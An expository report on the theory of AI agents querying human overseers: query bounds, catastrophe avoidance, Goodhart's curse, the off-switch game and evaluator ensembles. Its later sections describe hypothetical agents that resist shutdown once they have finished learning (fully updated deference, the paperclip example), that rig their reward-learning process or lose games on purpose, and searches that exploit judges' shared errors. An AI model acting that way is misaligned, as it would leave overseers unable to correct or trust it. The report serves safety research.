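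In *Knows What It Knows*, Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) studied learners that may say "I don't know" but may not give a wrong answer. Researchers call this KWIK learning, after the paper's title.

The paper's first example shows how guessing can fail. An agent travels repeatedly through a small road network and wants the lowest-cost route of three. The cost of each stretch of road is a weighted sum of three known features, but the agent doesn't know the weights. It tries the middle route, finds weights that match the costs it observed, and uses them to estimate the other two routes at 14 each, against 13 for the middle one. So it takes the middle route forever, although one of the others costs 12. A more careful learner would work out which costs its data determine and find that the cost of one stretch is completely undetermined. It could then try that stretch.

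In the formal version, an adversary picks the true hypothesis from a set that the learner knows, then presents inputs one at a time in any order. The learner either answers or says "I don't know", and it sees the correct answer only in the second case. A run fails if any answer is off by more than a tolerance ε. The learner must keep the probability of failure below δ and the number of times it says "I don't know" below a fixed bound.

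For a value-learning agent, each input is a plan, and the answer is whether the plan is better than the fallback. Saying "I don't know" amounts to a query. Two hypotheses that approve exactly the same plans count as one.

The simplest KWIK learner works by elimination. If its plausible hypotheses all agree about a plan, it gives their shared answer. If they disagree, it asks for the answer and discards the hypotheses that were wrong.

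Suppose the set H of value hypotheses is finite and contains the true one, and the overseer's answers contain no errors. The agent asks only about plans on which the remaining hypotheses disagree, so each answer eliminates at least one false hypothesis and never the true one. The agent can therefore make at most |H| − 1 queries, because after that many only the true hypothesis would remain. It also makes no mistakes, because it acts without asking only when all remaining hypotheses, including the true one, agree.

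This proof does not depend on where the plans come from. Li and colleagues wanted this generality because a learner's behaviour can affect which inputs it encounters. An agent that searches hard for high-scoring plans may use up its queries sooner, but optimization pressure cannot raise the cap on how many it can ask.

The number game from the start of this report had three rules, so its agent never needs more than two queries, even if it can name numbers up to a trillion. In practice it needs one. If it can name numbers up to 1,000, it asks about 999. A yes leaves only "all odd numbers", and a no leaves two rules that both allow 19.

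The cap can be low even when there are many possible plans. In another example from Li and colleagues, a bar has ten regulars. One of them starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a certain other regular is there to keep the peace. On a given night, 1,024 groups could turn up, but there are only 90 ways to assign the two roles. A landlord who wants to predict fights therefore needs at most 89 answers.

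Some infinite sets of hypotheses also require few questions. If value is a weighted sum of *d* known features, *d* exact answers about suitably different plans determine all the weights. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (Balsubramani, 2015) explains a procedure in which the learner calculates a new input's value if that input is a combination of inputs whose values it already knows, and asks otherwise. An agent with 50 unknown weights would need at most 50 such answers and could then value any plan, however extreme, much as one answer about flavour was enough for the greenhouse.

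### When answers are noisy

Overseers are not perfectly consistent, and this noise means an agent must ask far more questions. Suppose an overseer approves a certain kind of plan with some unknown probability, and the agent wants to estimate that probability to within ε = 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence (δ = 0.05). The bound from Li and colleagues is ln(2/δ)/(2ε²), or about 740 queries for that one kind of plan. For weighted sums of *d* features, noise raises their bound from *d* to roughly *d*³/ε⁴.

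Noise also makes the number of queries depend on how far the agent searches. Suppose value is a straight line through the fallback with an unknown slope, and the overseer's ratings have random errors with standard deviation 1. The agent needs to estimate the value of its favourite plan with a standard error of at most 0.5. At a distance of 1 from the fallback, this takes four ratings. Each time the agent doubles its reach, the standard error at the far end also doubles, and three more ratings at the new distance bring it back to 0.5. Reaching a distance of 1,024 takes ten doublings, and therefore 34 ratings in all.

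This growth is slow, but it requires the agent to ask about the remote plans themselves. If the overseer could only rate plans at a distance of 1, the agent would need about 4.2 million ratings to be equally sure about a plan at a distance of 1,024.

### When the cap is too high to help

Finite sets of hypotheses can be enormous. Suppose a plan is acceptable only if it has all of certain required features, and the agent doesn't know which of 50 features are required. That gives 2^50 hypotheses, about a quadrillion. Li and colleagues point out that a learner who is allowed mistakes can answer "no" whenever it is unsure and will be wrong at most 51 times. A KWIK learner may need on the order of 2^25 queries, or about 34 million, because the adversary can keep presenting plans whose rejection reveals very little. If the agent could compose its own questions, it would need only 50. For each feature,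 it would ask about a plan that lacks only that feature and learn from the answer whether the feature is required.

The worst case is an agent that considers every possible pattern of approval, because it has to ask about each plan once. For any plan it hasn't asked about, each hypothesis under which the plan is approved can be matched with one that is identical except that the plan is rejected. The hypotheses therefore disagree about every new plan, and an answer about one plan gives no information about the next. Searching harder doesn't affect whether the agent's favourite new plan is disputed, since a new plan chosen at random would be disputed as well.

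An agent with such a set of hypotheses can't generalize at all, so the designers have to leave some hypotheses out and risk excluding the true one.

The proof of the cap on queries assumes realizability, meaning that one of the agent's hypotheses is correct, so they can't all agree on a wrong answer. Jessica Taylor explained in her talk for MIRI that this assumption is unrealistic because the agent's hypotheses have to fit in its head and the universe is too big to fit there. Without realizability, the agent may rule out every hypothesis, but then it at least learns that its set was wrong. It may instead be left with hypotheses that agree on wrong answers, and the formal definition requires the bound on queries to hold even then.

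Li and colleagues left open the case where even the best hypothesis is slightly wrong. Szita and Szepesvári (2011) studied it in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* and found that learning can become substantially slower even for simple problems. According to Taylor and colleagues, the number of answers needed may be exponential in the number of features even if all the hypotheses are weighted sums, although *d* exact answers were enough for weighted sums when one of the hypotheses was true.

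Taylor suggested a weaker assumption, which she called a grain of truth. It requires the agent's prior to give every possible pattern of answers at least 1/k of the probability that a correct prior would give it. She reported encouraging early results for some cases, but the work was unfinished.

### A machine with 1,024 settings

For example, an agent might control a machine with settings numbered from 0 to 1,023. Higher settings produce more up to some limit, and any setting above the limit is worse than the fallback of leaving the machine at 0. The agent doesn't know the limit. It has 1,024 hypotheses, one for each possible limit, and it wants the highest acceptable setting.

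Suppose the agent always asks about the highest setting it hasn't ruled out. It starts with 1,023, which is acceptable under only one of its hypotheses. If the overseer refuses, the agent rules out that hypothesis and asks about 1,022, which is acceptable under only one of the remaining hypotheses. The remaining hypotheses disagree about each setting it asks about, until the overseer approves one or only setting 0 is left. This takes 1,023 queries if the limit is 0 or 1, which is exactly the KWIK cap. Averaged over all possible limits, it takes about 512.

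In *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum prove that an adversary can force the full |H| − 1 queries for this kind of problem, because whichever limits are still possible, some setting separates exactly one from the rest.

Bisection needs ten queries. The agent first asks about setting 512, which is acceptable under half of the hypotheses, so either answer rules out half of them. It then keeps asking about the middle of the remaining range. Doubling the number of settings would add one query to bisection, but it would double the worst-case number of queries for asking about favourites.

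The two agents have the same hypotheses, overseer and goal. Asking about the favourite is inefficient because the answer is almost certainly no. If all limits are equally likely, the first answer gives about 0.01 bits of information, compared with 1 bit for the question about 512. In this example, optimization pressure does harm by leading the agent to ask its overseer the least informative question it could.

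The number of questions also depends on the agent's attitude to risk. If settings are scored as in the number game, an acceptable setting is worth its own number and an unacceptable one is worth −1. An agent that maximizes its average score would first choose about 512, because higher settings are too likely to be rejected. Half the hypotheses rule out 512, so the agent asks the overseer. If the overseer says yes, the agent stops asking, because it prefers 512 to anything higher. If the overseer says no, it asks about 256. It makes about two queries on average and ends up with more than half of the best possible output, unless the limit is 0. Only an agent that insists on the best setting faces the long string of refusals.

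Bisection works here because the possible limits are ordered. For more general sets of hypotheses, the natural counterpart is to ask about the plan that divides the remaining hypotheses most evenly. Sanjoy Dasgupta proved in 2004 that if any method can find the true hypothesis in *m* queries, this method needs at most on the order of *m* × log |H| queries. *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* (2023) shows that avoiding the extra log |H| factor is computationally intractable in general.

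Some sets of hypotheses can't be divided evenly. Suppose the machine is a combination lock, and exactly one of its 1,024 settings is acceptable. Any question about a single setting separates one hypothesis from all the others, so an unlucky agent needs 1,023 queries, whatever order it asks them in.

#### Allowing a few mistakes

If the agent were allowed one mistake, it would need no queries for the lock. It could assume that every setting is unacceptable until that proved false, and it would then know the combination. Sayedi and colleagues show that allowing a few mistakes reduces the number of queries for every finite set of hypotheses. Their agent asks only when a large minority of its plausible hypotheses disagrees with the majority, and otherwise follows the majority. A mistake or a query therefore eliminates many hypotheses at once.

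| Mistakes allowed | Most queries needed with 1,024 hypotheses |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,023 |
| 1 | about 45 |
| 2 | about 30 |
| 10 | 0 |

If the agent is allowed ten mistakes, it can follow the majority of hypotheses every time, because each mistake rules out at least half of the remaining hypotheses. These figures assume that the agent learns of its mistakes and survives them.

### Why random tests are reassuring

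Most theory of active learning, in which a learner chooses the examples it wants labelled, assumes that the examples come at random from a fixed source. Elimination is the same procedure in both fields, as Balsubramani notes, but the stream of inputs differs.

Suppose somebody other than the agent picks the machine's settings at random, and the agent asks whenever a setting is disputed. After *t* settings, the chance that the next one is disputed is about 2/(*t* + 2), which is one in six after 10 settings and about one in fifty after 100. Over the first 1,000 settings, the agent asks only about 12 times.

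After 100 random settings, about 20 of the 1,024 are still disputed. These lie right next to the limit, so an agent looking for the highest acceptable setting goes straight to them, and its favourite unresolved setting is always one of them. A tester who watched this agent on random settings would come across a disputed one in only about 2 per cent of cases and would conclude that the agent hardly ever needs help.

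Random examples are still very useful to the agent. If it deals with 100 random settings first and only then asks about its favourites, it needs about ten more queries instead of hundreds.

The University of Washington's *Lecture 14* gives a standard guarantee for learners that receive random labelled examples. If the true hypothesis is in the set H, ln(|H|/δ)/ε examples are enough for an error rate of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. With 1,024 hypotheses, about 1,150 examples make it 99 per cent certain that the learner is wrong about no more than 1 per cent of random inputs. Because the bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses, it is far lower than the KWIK cap for large sets. However, it does not limit how often the agent's favourite input falls within that 1 per cent.

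#### The disagreement coefficient

In 2007, Steve Hanneke introduced the disagreement coefficient, which describes how quickly queries become rare when inputs are random. It is calculated from the hypotheses that are wrong about no more than a share *r* of random inputs. The share of all inputs on which at least two of them disagree is divided by *r*, and the coefficient is the largest value of this ratio over different sizes of *r*. Taylor and colleagues credit it with clarifying and improving the known limits on how many labels an active learner needs.

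On the machine, a hypothesis that is wrong about at most 1 per cent of settings puts the limit within ten settings of the right place. Together, these hypotheses disagree about 20 settings, or 2 per cent, so the coefficient is 2. Each time the maximum error of the plausible hypotheses halves, the agent asks questions half as often.

On the combination lock, any two hypotheses disagree on only two of the 1,024 settings, so every hypothesis is right about more than 99.8 per cent of them. But for each setting, one hypothesis approves it and the rest reject it, so together the hypotheses disagree on all 1,024. The coefficient is therefore about 512, and an agent may have to ask about almost every setting even though each of its hypotheses is nearly always right.

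The coefficient is defined for a particular distribution of inputs. Searching harder changes that distribution, so a coefficient that is low for ordinary plans may not be low for the plans an optimizer picks.

### When a mistake cannot be undone

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) drop the assumption that an agent can recover from its mistakes. In their model, the agent faces a long series of situations. In each one, it either acts or asks its overseer (the "mentor"), who shows what he would do. Every action has some chance of causing a catastrophe. The agent never observes these chances and can learn only from the mentor. Its regret is the mentor's probability of getting through the whole series without a catastrophe, minus its own.

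The agent also needs a way to apply an answer to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization", meaning that copying what the mentor did in a similar situation is almost as safe as doing what the mentor would do in this one. The loss from copying is at most a constant *L* times the distance between the two situations.

The first theorem covers any agent whose queries become a vanishing share of its steps as the series gets longer. In the worst case, the agent's regret approaches 1, so it almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. This holds even if the situations are random points on a line and the agent knows all of them in advance.

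The proof divides the line into sections. In each section, one of two actions is completely safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and the agent can't use the answer for one section to work out the answer for the next. Suppose there are a million steps, 10,000 sections and 1,000 queries, with *L* equal to 1. The agent has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and guesses wrong in about half of them. Each wrong action has at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, but the agent takes so many that its chance of avoiding catastrophe over all million steps is about 1 in 77,000.

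This works only if the number of sections is neither too small nor too large. With only 1,000 sections, the agent could ask about each one once. With a million, the sections would be so narrow that local generalization makes wrong actions almost harmless, and the agent would succeed at least 61 per cent of the time.

This resembles the agent that considers every pattern of approval, and it involves no search. The theorem also requires that either action could be the dangerous one. An agent with a safe fallback never has to guess, because it can take the fallback whenever it is unsure. The theorem is therefore about agents without a safe fallback, such as the anaesthetist in mid-operation.

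#### When a vanishing share of queries is enough

The paper's second main theorem is a positive result. It requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known set of policies that is simple enough in one of two senses.

A set of hypotheses has finite Littlestone dimension if an adversary can force only a bounded number of mistakes on a good learner, even when he picks each input after seeing the learner's earlier answers. For the machine with 1,024 settings, the most he can force is 10. If the dial were continuous, the number would be infinite, because there would be infinitely many possible limits between any two points.

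The VC dimension (named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) is the largest number of inputs on which the set contains every possible pattern of answers. It is 1 for the machine, whether or not the dial is continuous, because no limit could make a setting acceptable and a lower one unacceptable. A finite VC dimension is a weaker requirement, so Plaut and colleagues add a smoothness condition on the inputs. Under this condition, the adversary picks only a probability distribution for each input, and that distribution may not make any region more than 1/σ times as likely as it would be if all inputs were equally likely.

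Under either condition, their agent's regret and the share of steps on which it asks both go to 0 as the series gets longer. The agent keeps a weight for each policy in a simplified version of the set and lowers the weights of those that turn out wrong. It occasionally queries the mentor at random, which keeps mistakes rare. It also asks whenever it is about to take an action that the mentor has not taken in a sufficiently similar earlier situation, which limits the harm from each mistake.

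The guarantee weakens quickly as situations become more complicated. If a situation takes *n* numbers to describe, the bound on queries over *T* steps grows roughly as *T* to the power (4*n* + 1)/(4*n* + 2).

| Numbers needed to describe a situation | Bound on queries grows as | Growth in *T* that halves the bound on the query rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *T*^(5/6) | 64 times |
| 2 | *T*^(9/10) | about 1,000 times |
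| 5 | *T*^(21/22) | about 4 million times |
| 10 | *T*^(41/42) | about 4 trillion times |

These are upper limits, and a real agent might ask far fewer questions. But if an agent needs even ten numbers to describe its situation, a proof that questions "eventually" become rare is no practical help to its overseer.

A KWIK learner may need 1,023 queries on the combination lock, even though the lock's Littlestone dimension is only 1. This is consistent with the theorem because KWIK forbids all mistakes, while Plaut and colleagues allow minor ones. They also prove that finite VC dimension and smooth inputs are not enough without local generalization.

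#### When actions change what comes next

In that model, the agent and the mentor are judged on the same series of situations. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) let the agent's actions determine which situations it meets next. The agent is never reset, and some situations are irreversible. The agent must now collect reward as well as avoid disaster, and its reward is compared with what the mentor would have collected from the same start.

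A choice between two unmarked doors illustrates the difficulty. One door leads to high reward forever, the other to low reward forever. An agent that learns only by trying can't reliably do well, whatever method it uses, but asking the mentor one question solves the problem.

Under standard assumptions from online learning, together with local generalization, they prove that an agent needs to query on only a vanishing share of steps for its average reward per step to approach the mentor's. They do this by showing that any method that reliably avoids catastrophe in the earlier model also earns high reward in the new one. The bound on total regret grows roughly as *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2), so it too becomes very weak when situations are complicated.

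Vanessa Kosoy reached a related result earlier, in work on delegative reinforcement learning (2019), for a finite number of situations and a finite set of hypotheses that contains the truth. As Plaut and colleagues describe it, Kosoy's agent can eventually do better than its mentor, who only has to take safe actions and have some chance of taking the best one. The regret bound is proportional to the number of situations, which is a serious limitation for an agent that rarely sees the same situation twice.

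#### A pessimist that stops asking

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) assumes much less about the environment. What happens next may depend on everything that has happened before, and no situation need ever recur. The agent assigns a probability to each of a countable set of world models. It takes the most probable models until their probabilities add up to, say, 95 per cent, and judges every plan by the worst outcome that any of them predicts.

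To decide whether to hand over to its mentor, the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs and calculates how well the mentor would do. If the result exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor takes the next action.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability that the agent hands over to the mentor goes to 0, and that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before, even if its designers never thought to describe that event. This result holds for any class of events chosen in advance, provided the agent has a suitable list of models.

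The agent asks less over time for two reasons. It learns from what the mentor does, and it scores disputed plans by their worst case, so it seldom ranks them first and seldom needs permission to carry them out.

The proofs assume that the true models of the world and the mentor are on the agent's lists. They also assume that the agent can calculate its beliefs exactly, which is generally intractable. A probability that goes to 0 may also take arbitrarily long to become small.

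### When the agent chooses its own inputs

None of these papers models a planner that searches for high-scoring plans and asks about the disputed ones, so any conclusion drawn from their results about such a planner is an inference from their assumptions.

The KWIK cap carries over unchanged. It allows for an adversary who picks the worst possible inputs, and the agent's own search can't be worse than that. The positive theorem for finite Littlestone dimension carries over for the same reason, because each input may depend in any way on earlier events. A continuous dial falls outside that theorem, but the agent can round it to a finite number of settings. (Plaut and colleagues also show that some sets with infinite Littlestone dimension can be learned anyway.)

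The guarantee for random examples does not apply to plans chosen by optimization, and neither does a disagreement coefficient calculated from ordinary plans. Smoothness is an intermediate assumption, and its guarantee weakens by a calculable amount as optimization pressure increases. Suppose the agent draws *N* plans uniformly at random and takes the one with the highest score. The chosen plan is at most *N* times as likely to fall in any given region as a single random draw, so the smoothness condition holds with σ = 1/*N*. The guarantee holds for any fixed *N*, but the regret bound and the main term of the query bound grow in proportion to *N*. The condition fails for an agent that always finds the single best plan, because all the probability is then on one point.

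The bound on queries also grows with the *n*th power of the spread of the inputs, meaning the greatest distance between any two of them. This corresponds to the race between answers and search described at the start of the report. Under the general form of the bound, the guarantee holds only if the spread grows more slowly than the square root of the number of steps when one number describes a plan, the sixth root when two numbers do, and the 110th root when ten do. The theorem therefore wouldn't cover an agent that keeps expanding its reach at any substantial rate. That doesn't prove the agent would have to keep asking, since a linear set of hypotheses can extrapolate much further than nearest neighbours can.

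Local generalization is probably the assumption most at risk from a strong search. It requires that similar plans can safely share an answer. If the agent measures similarity by weight and appearance, the fake sandwich from the lunch example counts as similar to a real one, and the agent will treat the overseer's approval of the real sandwich as approval of the fake. Plaut and colleagues require only that some description of the inputs exists under which similar plans deserve similar answers. Their agent doesn't have to know that description, but the distances it uses to decide when to ask must come from it, and an agent that searches for easy ways to score well will tend to find the plans where its distances are wrong.

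## Theory of shared errors: when all hypotheses agree and are wrong

The greenhouse agent needed only one answer about flavour. Suppose the overseer told it that people don't mind the new flavour at all. The agent would then be unsure only about how much people value a larger harvest. Every dose's lead over the fallback would be ten times the disagreement about that lead, so almost no hypothesis would rank any dose below the fallback.

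Suppose the additive also damages the soil, which lowers the true value by 0.1 per unit of dose, and none of the agent's hypotheses includes the soil.

| Largest dose available | Lead | Disagreement | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.07 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 0.24 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 0.46 | −5.4 |

The agent always takes the largest dose it can get and never asks anyone, although the best dose is 9. Its hypotheses have a shared error, which is a mistake they all make, so it causes no disagreement. The theorems that cap the number of queries exclude this case by assuming realizability, meaning that one of the hypotheses is correct.

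### True values, the target and the estimate

An agent can get into this position by learning. Yudkowsky's argument for this, in Arbital's *Goodhart’s Curse*, uses three quantities:

- V is what people truly value.
- T is the target that the designers formally gave the agent, hoping that it means V.
- U is the agent's current estimate of T, or its probability distribution over what T might be.

The plausible hypotheses and their weights make up U. Disagreement among the hypotheses reflects the agent's uncertainty about T but gives no information about the gap between T and V. In the greenhouse, T might be how satisfied customers are with the tomatoes, while V also includes the soil.

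Before the agent knew about flavour, it had reason to ask an overseer about a dose of 100. The overseer might have refused that plan because of the soil, even though the agent was asking only because of the flavour. The agent's uncertainty about flavour protected the soil by coincidence. Once the agent has its answer, it no longer shows such plans to anyone.

In Yudkowsky's own, more dramatic example, the designers define human values by some relation to human brains. A young agent knows little about brains, so it treats what people say and do as evidence about T, such as somebody telling it that killing the cat is bad. Later it scans a brain in molecular detail and works out exactly what T is: giving people heroin. People shout at it to stop, but the shouting is no longer evidence about T, because the agent already knows every fact that the definition depends on. T was wrong from the beginning,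 but the agent's ignorance had kept it away from the options where this mattered.

Yudkowsky expects a wide search to find options where the agent underestimates its uncertainty about T, and options where it knows T well but T differs from V. Better learning reduces the first danger but not the second, and it removes the uncertainty that used to make the agent hesitate.

For this to happen, the options that T gets wrong must also score well on T. Large doses of the additive do, because it raises the harvest as well as ruining the soil. An error about something that no high-scoring plan affects would do little harm. Yudkowsky concedes on his page that nobody had yet convincingly written out the exact conditions for the problem. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* addresses that gap.

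If designers made the agent's uncertainty permanent, so that no observation could reduce it, human behaviour couldn't reduce it either, and the agent would again ignore people shouting "stop". They could instead make its uncertainty so broad that it always covers V, and make the agent very averse to risk. Yudkowsky worries that such an agent would never act, or that its programmers would get impatient and switch off the caution in cases that seemed safe.

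### Fully updated deference

Some researchers want to use an agent's uncertainty about human preferences to keep it under human control. Their basic model comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues. A robot's goal is to satisfy a human's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are. It can carry out a plan without oversight, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let the human decide. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) sets the value of switching off at 0 and assumes that the human knows the plan's value, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it.

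If the human allows the plan exactly when its value is positive, the robot never loses by letting the human decide. Its gain over acting at once is the value of a perfect answer, which the earlier formula gives. For a plan with an average score of 1, the gain depends on the disagreement as follows.

| Disagreement about the plan | Gain from letting the human decide |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.083 |
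| 0.5 | 0.0042 |
| 0.25 | 0.000002 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an uncertain robot has a positive incentive to let a somewhat rational human switch it off. But the incentive shrinks very quickly as the robot learns, and a tiny loss from waiting would eventually outweigh it. The robot calculates the gain from its own hypotheses, so a plan that is terrible according to V doesn't increase the incentive if it scores well under all of them.

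Once the agent has learned all it can about T from people, it has no further reason to let them stop or correct it, a problem MIRI calls fully updated deference. If the agent can foresee this, it may have a reason to resist being switched off even before it has finished learning.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the argument with an agent that thinks people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer reaches for the off switch. The agent infers that blue paperclips were wrong. If it now makes half red paperclips and half yellow staples, it gets half the possible score. If it expects people to achieve 70 per cent of the possible score once it lets them take over, being switched off is better than making the mixture. But it could get the full score by avoiding the switch,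 finding out which of the two remaining hypotheses is right, and acting on it. This would be a disaster if people want neither paperclips nor staples.

Russell replied that the example works only because the agent initially gave zero probability to everything except those three goals. He wants the agent to start from a weak prior, one that rules out very little, and to converge gradually. He also pointed out that continuing to observe is a plan the agent can propose. There is no problem if observing is certain to be harmless, but if it might do harm, for instance because the agent is blocking a railway line, the agent can't be sure that people will allow it, so it has the usual reason to let them decide.

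Yudkowsky answered that the agent can stop exploring before it is certain. It stops when it no longer expects to find evidence that would resolve its remaining uncertainty, and it can foresee that moment and protect itself in advance. He expects that any learning rule people can currently state would by then have settled on an average far from human values. But he agreed with Russell that a correct rule for learning human values is almost certainly simpler than the values themselves, so asking a machine to learn them is progress.

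Russell also considered an agent whose prior rules out the exact truth but includes something close to it. He argued that if maximizing the learned goal gives people at least 99.9 per cent of what the right goal would have given them, they are probably much better off than without help. This is hard to dispute, but it assumes that the results are close, which a small error in the goal doesn't guarantee. Suppose the damage to the soil lowers the true value by only 0.01 per unit of dose. The best dose is then 99, so an agent that ignores the soil loses almost nothing if it can get 100 units. If it can get 1,000, it uses them all and the true value is −3.1, when 3.6 was possible.

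For Astral Codex Ten, the main question is whether the agent could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct. If V is among the agent's hypotheses and the evidence can single it out, the agent learns V, and little is lost when it stops deferring. If V is missing, the agent's uncertainty will not keep the off switch working. Russell's reply is therefore a strong argument for choosing broad priors, but a weaker one for relying on uncertainty as a backup when the prior is wrong. In the LessWrong discussion *Utility uncertainty vs expected information gain*, a commenter accepts that uncertainty about the goal matters only while the agent can still learn about it, but doesn't find fully updated deference a very compelling problem.

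### When the agent chooses its own evidence

Uncertainty can also disappear because the agent has chosen whom to ask. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Success as a banker is easier and brings a reward of 10, compared with 1 for success as a doctor. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child asks the mother. Her answer removes all uncertainty about the goal, but the child learns nothing from it because the child already knew what she would say.

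Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's actions can change which goal it should expect to learn. An agent can still manipulate a process that isn't riggable. In another of their examples, an agent is about to play chess, and a coin toss decides both its colour and which colour's victory earns the reward. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards without swapping the colours. Each reward still has a probability of one half, so the process isn't riggable. But the agent makes the swap because it will then be rewarded if its opponent wins, and losing on purpose is easier than winning.

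They prefer what they call an uninfluenceable process, in which the right goal depends only on facts that the agent can discover but not change. If the child's parents are certain to agree, asking either one is uninfluenceable. Such a process removes the incentive to manipulate the answer, but T can still differ from V. The agent that scanned a brain learned a fact about brains and still ended up with the wrong goal.

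### Shared and private error

The preprint *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) works out what disagreement in an ensemble of judges can and can't reveal. The judges are reward models or language models that score answers, and in the algebra each one can stand for a value hypothesis.

In the simplest version, the score that a judge gives an answer is the answer's true quality, plus a shared error *c* that is the same for every judge, plus a private error *u* that is independent for each judge. Afrin and Shihab measure disagreement by the variance of the judges' scores, the square of the standard deviation used so far. With J judges:

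- The variance of the average score's error is Var(*c*) + Var(*u*)/J.
- The expected disagreement is Var(*u*) × (J − 1)/J.

The shared error appears only in the first formula. Suppose there are four judges and the private variance is 1. With no shared error, the expected disagreement is 0.75 and the variance of the average's error is 0.25. If the shared variance rises to 1, the expected disagreement stays at 0.75, but the variance of the average's error grows to 1.25, five times as large.

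Disagreement can even rise while the average's error falls. Private errors with a variance of 4 and no shared error would raise the expected disagreement to 3, but the variance of the average's error would be only 1. An overseer who trusted the panel with less disagreement would therefore choose the less accurate one.

More scores from the same judges can't reveal an error they all share. If all four judges give an answer 8 points, it may be worth 8, or it may be worth 2 with every judge scoring it 6 points too high. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general. If we add any pattern of shared errors that averages zero across the answers to the true qualities, and subtract it from every judge's error, all the scores stay the same, so no statistic calculated from them can distinguish the two cases. Finding the shared error requires evidence from outside the ensemble or further assumptions about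 how the errors arise.

Some shared errors are harmless. If every judge adds 3 points to every answer to a question, the ranking of those answers doesn't change. An error that raised the scores of every plan and the fallback equally would also be harmless. The dangerous errors are those that favour some options over others, because a search can select for them.

#### What a search gains from shared error

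Suppose a language model writes K answers and the ensemble picks the one with the highest average score. Let *v* be the variance of the error in that average. Afrin and Shihab show that, apart from any error common to all the answers, the winner's score overstates its quality by at most √(2*v* ln K) on average. The winner's quality falls short of the best answer's by at most twice that amount.

The winner's error can't be larger than the largest of the K errors. If the errors are sub-Gaussian, meaning no more prone to extremes than a bell curve with variance *v*, the chance that a given one exceeds *t* is at most e^(−t²/(2*v*)). The chance that any of the K errors exceeds *t* is at most K times that bound, and this larger bound becomes small only once *t* is well above √(2*v* ln K).

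For the four judges, the bound on the average overstatement is:

| Answers searched | No shared error | Shared variance of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| 1,000 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.6 | 5.9 |

Going from a thousand answers to a million raises the bound by only about 41 per cent, while the shared error more than doubles the bound in every row. Adding judges reduces only the private part of the error. With 100 judges, the variance of the average's error falls to 0.01 if they share no error, but only to 1.01 if the shared variance is 1.

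These are upper limits. To estimate typical values, suppose true quality and all the errors are independent and normally distributed, and true quality also has a variance of 1. If the shared error has a variance of 1 too, the best-scoring of 10,000 answers has an average score of about 5.8, of which about 2.6 is true quality, 2.6 is shared error and 0.6 is private error. Without shared error, the winner's true quality would average about 3.4. The judges' expected disagreement about the winner is 0.75 with or without shared error, the same as for a random answer, so we can't tell from their scores that the search has selected for so much shared error.

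The winner is still well above average in this model, so a shared error can inflate a score without leading to disaster. The greenhouse outcome was worse because the error grew with the dose while the benefit levelled off. The square-root bound requires the errors to have thin tails, and Afrin and Shihab stress that a variance estimate is not evidence of this. Their bound also covers a search that adapts to earlier scores, but only if the errors still average zero given everything the search has already found. That condition fails once the search has found a way to get inflated scores from the judges.

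### How much error real judges share

A common measure of shared error is the number of independent judges that would be as useful as the actual panel. If the errors of J judges have an average correlation of ρ, this effective number is J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ). In the four-judge example with equal shared and private variances, ρ is 0.5 and the effective number is 1.6. With a thousand such judges, it would still be slightly less than 2.

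*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine language models acting as judges. They came from seven families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong if it differed from the majority. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. The equivalent number was 2.35 and 2.48 on two similar datasets, and 2.0 on a test of preferences between answers.

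If the models had made their errors independently, all nine should have been wrong on fewer than one item in 1,000. In fact, they were all wrong on 51. About half of the wrong answers on these items were "contradiction", although that was the correct label for only 16.5 per cent of items, so the models seem to share a bias toward that answer.

In Kohli's figures, all nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items, and 29 of those answers were wrong. The panel's majority was wrong on 280 items altogether. A system that consulted a person whenever the judges disagreed would therefore have caught about 90 per cent of the panel's mistakes, but it would have needed 681 queries, and 9 per cent of the remaining answers would still have been wrong. Disagreement was a useful but incomplete warning here, even though nobody was searching for items that would fool the panel.

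Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. But when he compared the panel with simulated independent judges, differences in item difficulty, measured by human disagreement, explained only 7 per cent of the shortfall in accuracy. The models are older than today's strongest, so the result doesn't establish how much error newer models share.

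Afrin and Shihab ran audits of reward models with a search over up to 32 answers. In the earlier audit, they tested panels of judges on 200 prompts, with answers from two small language models. Four judges from three model families were equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges. Compared with a single judge, the panel reduced the overstatement of the winning answer's quality by 33 per cent for one generator and 46 per cent for the other, but it reduced the loss of quality relative to the best available answer by only 10 and 16 per cent.

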